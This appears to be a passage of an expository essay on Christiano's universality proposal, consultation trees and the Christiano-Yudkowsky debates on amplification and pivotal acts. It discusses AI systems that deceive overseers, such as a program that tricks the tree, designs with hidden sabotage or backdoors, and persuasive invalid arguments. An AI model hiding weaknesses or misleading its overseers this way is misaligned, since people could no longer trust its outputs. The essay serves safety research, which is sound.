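In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a vaguer idea, examining why a reporter's answers fit together. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. Both reporters' answers meet this expectation. The translator's do because the predictor itself represents diamonds as things that usually stay where they are, while the simulator's do because it searches for stories that people would find consistent.

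Running the predictor on many inputs can confirm the pattern but doesn't show why it holds. A better explanation might point to one neuron that represents the diamond's presence after ten minutes, another that represents its presence after eleven, and a strong connection between them. If people could find such explanations automatically, they could prefer reporters whose answers are consistent because of facts about the predictor.

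In later research, ARC looks for such explanations in the form of heuristic arguments. Like the argument about twin primes, these are less certain than proofs. For example, suppose a neuron is active exactly when two others are both active, and each of those is active on 10% of inputs. If we know nothing else, we can treat the two as independent and estimate that the neuron is active on 1% of inputs. If we then find that the two always respond to the same feature, we raise the estimate to 10%. As we find more of the network's structure, we can improve the argument without starting again.

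In the vault example, a good explanation of the predictor's usual behaviour would show that the camera displays a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If a new plan leads to the same picture for a different reason, people should be suspicious even if they can't tell what it is. This would avoid some of the work universality demands, since nobody would have to translate all of the predictor's knowledge into English.

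The method works only if short enough explanations exist, as ARC conjectures in its no-coincidence principle, and if someone can find them. Matolcsi's 2025 objection also applies, because an explanation that refers only to an AI system's competence would not show whether the diamond was safe. The 2026 reply to him gives a reason to expect the right explanation to expose a hidden plan, but no method for finding that explanation in a real network.

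## Whether knowing enough means being able to do world-altering tasks

Suppose a consultation tree passes Christiano's test. It then knows whatever any program of a certain size knows, but its builders may want it to do something, such as design a machine or solve a research problem that would make AI safer. Whether they can get this from the tree depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The tree dominates every computation that fits within a budget of N.
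2. Some computation within that budget knows how to do the task.
3. The tree can state this knowledge as answers to questions.
4. People can find the right questions within the tree's own budget.

If all four are true, people can use the tree to learn how to do the task. A good test case is designing a nuclear power plant that runs on thorium dissolved in molten salt and is safe and cheap enough to replace coal. Designing the plant wouldn't change the overall risk from AI, but a tree that couldn't do it would probably also fail at harder tasks that would change that risk.

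### What a program has to know about the plant

A program can contain a working design without knowing that it works. Some programs long enough to print a blueprint will print an excellent one by luck, and the tree doesn't have to match them. The tree has to match a program of size N only if the program both contains a good design and does the work that shows the design is good.

We can roughly estimate N for tasks that people could eventually do themselves. If 1,000 engineers working 250 days a year could design the plant in 20 years, the design would take five million days of thought. N would have to be about five million one-day consultations for the tree to contain the engineers' reasoning.

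But engineers also run experiments. If nobody has measured how fast hot salt corrodes a new alloy, a program would have to calculate it from basic physics, which might require a program far larger than N. A tree that dominates every program of size N may therefore be unable to finish the design, though it could still recommend the measurement and continue once someone had made it.

Nobody can estimate N this way for tasks that people couldn't do in any reasonable time. The most convincing evidence that some program knows how to do such a task would be a trained AI system that can do it.

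### Getting the design out of the tree

Dominance means that an observer can trust the tree's expected value for any quantity she asks about, but a blueprint combines many choices. A simplified plant with 40 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain alloy for the pipes, has about 1.1 trillion possible designs. Even if the tree's value for every design were correct, people who asked about one design at a time would need about a trillion questions to find the best.

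They need far fewer questions if a program has already chosen a good design and they can refer to that program. They ask whether its design uses the alloy, then ask about each remaining choice, and have the whole design after 40 questions. The program knows what it chose, so a tree that dominates the program knows it too. A real blueprint might fill a one-megabyte file, which would take eight million yes-or-no questions unless the tree could return the file in one answer.

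Without such a program, people could ask whether any good design uses the alloy. But the tree may be nearly certain that one does without knowing what it looks like. If people choose the alloy because of this answer, they may get stuck several choices later, when the tree no longer knows which options lead to a good design.

In the idealized version, a perfect search solves most of this problem. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah considers whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. One program analyzes theorems, another examines neural networks and a third predicts how democratic institutions will respond. The search picks the program with the most important arguments without using any of the tree's computation, so the tree should need only about as much computation as that program used. For the plant, the search would pick the program with the best design.

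The tree must still put what the program knows into plain English, and Shah isn't sure that this will work. If the program is a detailed simulation of the plant, for example, the tree needs a bridging hypothesis to infer from the simulated atoms that a pipe will crack. The tree could avoid the translation by giving people the program's code to run, but they would then be relying on the program, and the tree would have added nothing to their safety.

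Experiments with language models give only mixed evidence that a large group of model calls can find the right questions. Meyerson and colleagues gave their system the strategy in advance, and in Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 needed hints to divide mathematics and computer science problems well. Finding the right questions about the thorium plant could be much harder, because nobody has built that problem out of smaller ones.

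### The tree as an overseer

Some people would like to build a consultation tree instead of a powerful AI system because they hope the tree would be safer. The idealized tree seems to make this possible, but it relies on a perfect search that nobody can carry out.

The practical version in *Towards formalizing universality* avoids this problem by letting the tree inspect the powerful system. For example, the people in the tree can study the calculations and training data of a neural network that can design thorium plants. Without such a network, they would have to work out the design themselves.

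In the practical version, a system that can do the task exists before the tree knows how to do it. The tree can therefore oversee the system, but can't serve as a weaker substitute for it. People could use the tree to check whether the network's design would work and whether it contained a hidden weakness, so they wouldn't have to reject every design they couldn't follow. But someone would have to train the powerful network first, and keep it from doing harm in the meantime.

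Iterated amplification could make this safer by keeping the overseer slightly ahead of the network in every round of training. If every round works, any network that can design the plant will have an overseer that knows everything the network knows throughout its training.

### Knowing what is best and doing it

Even a tree that gives excellent answers may not choose good actions. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* distinguishes the two abilities. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict in which direction its estimates are wrong. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but if it is epistemically efficient, you can't know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can never think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than its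 own.

Christiano's formula is very close to epistemic efficiency. If we move both of its terms to one side, it becomes

𝔼[X − 𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 0

The difference X − 𝔼¹[X] is the error in the tree's answer. The observer expects this error to average zero, whatever she learns about the two reasoners. Dominance is therefore epistemic efficiency relative to someone who may also learn what the second reasoner believes.

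Financial markets show that efficient estimates can fall far short of instrumental efficiency. Hardly anyone can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of large companies a month ahead, so these prices are roughly efficient as estimates. But nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get a design for a thorium plant that is at least as good as any a person could suggest. Mistakes can also go uncorrected even when prices reflect them. A company's shares often rise as soon as it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that he was a bad choice but had no way to profit from replacing him.

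A reader's comment on *Towards formalizing universality* applied the distinction to Christiano's two examples of a program C that tries to trick the tree. In the first, the tree knows about a predictable flaw in its own reasoning, which the reader suggested roughly corresponds to being epistemically efficient relative to C. In the second, the tree knows about a backdoor in a computer C has designed, which the reader matched to instrumental efficiency. The comparison fits the first example well. It fits the second less closely because Christiano claims only that the tree would know about the backdoor, and someone would still have to act on that knowledge by refusing to build the computer.

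People can turn good estimates into good decisions if they have a list of options. Suppose the tree values three plant designs at 4, 6 and 7. If people build the one valued at 7, an observer who trusts the tree expects them to do at least as well as they would with either of the others. An engineer who thinks of a fourth design can add it to the list, and people will build it if the tree values it at 9, so she can't expect her own ideas to beat this procedure. But the tree may judge designs well and still need another system to find them. A program that has searched a trillion designs may have found one worth 50, and the list will include it only if the program proposes it or the tree produces it.

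A commenter on the Arbital entry argued that little of interest depends on whether an AI system is smarter than people in every way. Similarly, a tree could design the plant without knowing everything that every program of size N knows, such as whether Bob is bluffing at poker. A tree that fails a universality test could therefore still be useful for world-altering tasks. Universality matters more when the tree oversees another system, because nobody can list in advance all the knowledge that system might use against people.

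### Convincing answers that are wrong

The tree's design may not work even if all four premises are true, because dominance concerns what an observer trusts. Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter that a perfect search for the most convincing argument may find one that is convincing for the wrong reasons. The definition of universality doesn't rule this out, because we may trust a tree that gives convincing but invalid arguments.

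For example, suppose the search goes through a trillion designs, each with an argument that it is safe. A thousand of the designs are safe and have convincing arguments, but people also accept one in a million of the unsafe ones. They then accept about a million unsafe designs, so an observer who knows this gives an accepted design only about a 0.1% chance of being safe. A tree that is nearly certain the design is safe therefore doesn't dominate anything for her.

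But suppose the observer believes that people accept only one bad design in a quadrillion. She then expects almost every accepted design to be safe, as the tree does, so Christiano's formula can hold even though the plant may still melt down. The definition therefore rules out convincing but invalid arguments only to the extent that the observer knows how easily they fool people.

Shah thinks, though he isn't sure, that Christiano hopes to handle such arguments by restricting what people in the tree read and by having the tree check its own transcripts. Engineers designing a power plant could also build a small prototype and correct their mistakes, but a world-altering task may not allow a second attempt. Christiano agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. But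 he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then.

### Yudkowsky's objection to amplified humans

Yudkowsky doubts that a tree of people could reach powerful ideas without losing what makes it safe. In March 2018 he wrote a critique of iterated amplification, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies. He compares the tree to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order a meal he likes. Yudkowsky argues that good people in a tree can likewise guide only the reasoning they understand.

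As a test, he asked how the copies in the tree could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how slopes change. Each copy lives for one day, starts with arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He chose this method because no everyday metaphor would let someone who doesn't understand calculus use it in an engineering design. He thinks the copies could succeed only by carrying out the steps of an intelligent program they don't understand, in which case they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or for evil.

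On this view, the tree might output a design for the plant, but only by running a program whose knowledge it can't report. The tree would then have the program's abilities without dominating the program.

Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a system made of good parts must be good. He thought harmful behaviour came from particular kinds of optimization. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability but not harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that the plan fails if extra ability always requires harmful optimization, and saw the disagreement as being about how well people can divide up intellectual work. He hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

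Yudkowsky also questioned whether amplification can keep adding ability. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, improved by training a network on the results of a search and then searching again with the better network. The rules of Go determine who wins, so there was always an outside standard to correct it. He contrasted this with a network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to go straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then run the second for another 200. But if the first network stops improving at some point, the second will stop there too, because nothing outside the procedure shows which moves are better.

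Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as necessary. He thinks even people who each have only a short time will eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. If so, this limit doesn't prevent a tree from designing the plant, provided people could eventually have designed it themselves. The limit is more serious if the task requires an idea that people could never reach.

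Training a model to imitate the people in the tree also poses a problem. Yudkowsky points out that imitating someone exactly is often harder than outperforming them. A Go program needs less ability to beat a particular master than to imitate him so well that scholars can't tell the difference. An AI system that could convincingly imitate people of below-average intelligence for a day would already be very powerful. So developers who wanted the tree as a safe alternative to a powerful AI system would have to build a powerful AI system first.

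Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He hopes that imperfect copies can make many mistakes without pursuing harmful goals, as long as a smarter overseer understands what they are doing. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if someone showed him that informed oversight was impossible.

Yudkowsky's example of a puzzle-solving program shows why this overseer needs to know so much. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A plant could similarly pass every performance test and still contain a deliberate weakness. An overseer that dominated the designer would know about the weakness because the designer did.

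Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed less than one might expect about how much slowdown would be acceptable. Yudkowsky said he would start to take a practical interest in amplification if, among other things, it could perform a world-altering task with a slowdown of about 20 to 1 instead of a million to 1. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly too much.

Four years later, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that progress in language models had made imitation more promising. He gave something like a 50% chance that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when AI transforms the world. This makes it more likely that developers could afford to build models of the people in the tree, but those people might still be unable to understand the ideas that the task requires.

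### Strong tasks and weak systems

Yudkowsky calls a world-altering task a pivotal act if it prevents anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. In late 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed several ways to get such an act from a limited system. The researcher Richard Ngo had suggested AI systems that help with alignment research, or that only state plans and leave people to carry them out. A consultation tree would do something similar.

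Yudkowsky said that asking a safely weak system to do a task that could save the world is like asking for "nonwet water". He thinks leaving the execution to people helps very little, because a plan powerful enough to save the world can also destroy it if people carry it out without understanding it. A system whose plans are too weak to do serious harm would, in his view, be practically useless.

He blames much of the optimism about limited systems on vague examples. When asked how powerful a system is, optimists may imagine it giving people complete instructions for building tiny machines out of proteins, but when asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. A single example makes this switch harder. If an AI system sends megabytes of instructions to small machines that put trillions of atoms in place, it is clearly powerful, but no human could check what all the instructions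 are for.

Universality is a proposal for this situation. No single person could check the instructions, but a tree that dominated the system would know what they were for because the system knew. Yudkowsky's example therefore shows how much the tree would have to understand before people could safely use the instructions, but not that universality is impossible.

Shah was more hopeful. He argued that a plan could cause extinction only if it were too complicated for the people carrying it out to notice where it led, and that measures such as separating planning from execution raise the level of intelligence an AI system needs to produce such a plan. He saw a reasonable chance that these measures would keep people safe until AI systems were intelligent enough for a pivotal act. He expected AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deeper planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected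 a sharper change.

In 2022 Yudkowsky went further and argued that there is no pivotal act weak enough to be safe. To show how much power one would take, he used the example of destroying every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI, though he did not recommend it. He also argued that people couldn't check a pivotal plan before carrying it out, because if they could understand all its effects, the system that produced it would be much weaker than they were in that field, and so too weak for a pivotal act.

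Christiano replied that this is probably wrong, because in virtually every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He is surely right about many parts of the thorium plant. Engineers might need years to find a suitable alloy but could test a proposed one in months. But his own work on debate showed that a false argument can have an error that is extremely hard to find. Checking that a plant produces electricity may also be much easier than checking that it contains no sabotage. His general point is therefore a good reason to expect AI systems to be useful, but a weaker reason to think people could detect a plan to deceive them.

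### Many contributions instead of one

Christiano also argues that people don't need a single pivotal act. He says aligned AI systems could reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up opportunities for explosive growth that an unaligned system might otherwise have taken. If twenty such contributions each removed a tenth of the remaining risk, they would remove about 88% of the original risk, although none would be decisive.

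Christiano considers some of the acts Yudkowsky discusses dangerous in themselves. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary influence on policy, though difficult, is more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks.

He also expects AI systems to become useful before they become catastrophically dangerous. They could suggest ideas, find problems with those ideas and propose changes. He thinks that by the time they can double the speed of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. For large technical projects, developers would probably train them on smaller tasks with quick feedback and combine their work, with many people involved at first. For the plant, one system might propose alloys while another calculated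 how heat flows through the pipes, and engineers would test the results.

This makes it easier to satisfy the premise that some program of size N knows how to do the task, because each part of the plant requires less knowledge than the whole. An overseer for one part could also be smaller. But a project can contain knowledge that none of its parts has. For example, the system that chooses an alloy may not know how hot the pipes will get, and the system that calculates the heat may not know at what temperature the alloy cracks. An overseer of either system alone could miss the danger. To avoid this, the tree would have to dominate the whole project as a single computation, which again requires a larger budget.

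The developers who create the risk also have to use contributions of this kind. If one careless developer ignores all twenty, most of the danger may remain, which is why Yudkowsky looks for an act that would stop every competitor. Christiano agrees that getting everyone not to build powerful AI would be very difficult. A low-overhead universal overseer could make careful developers more competitive by letting them safely use designs they would otherwise have to reject, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a system without one.
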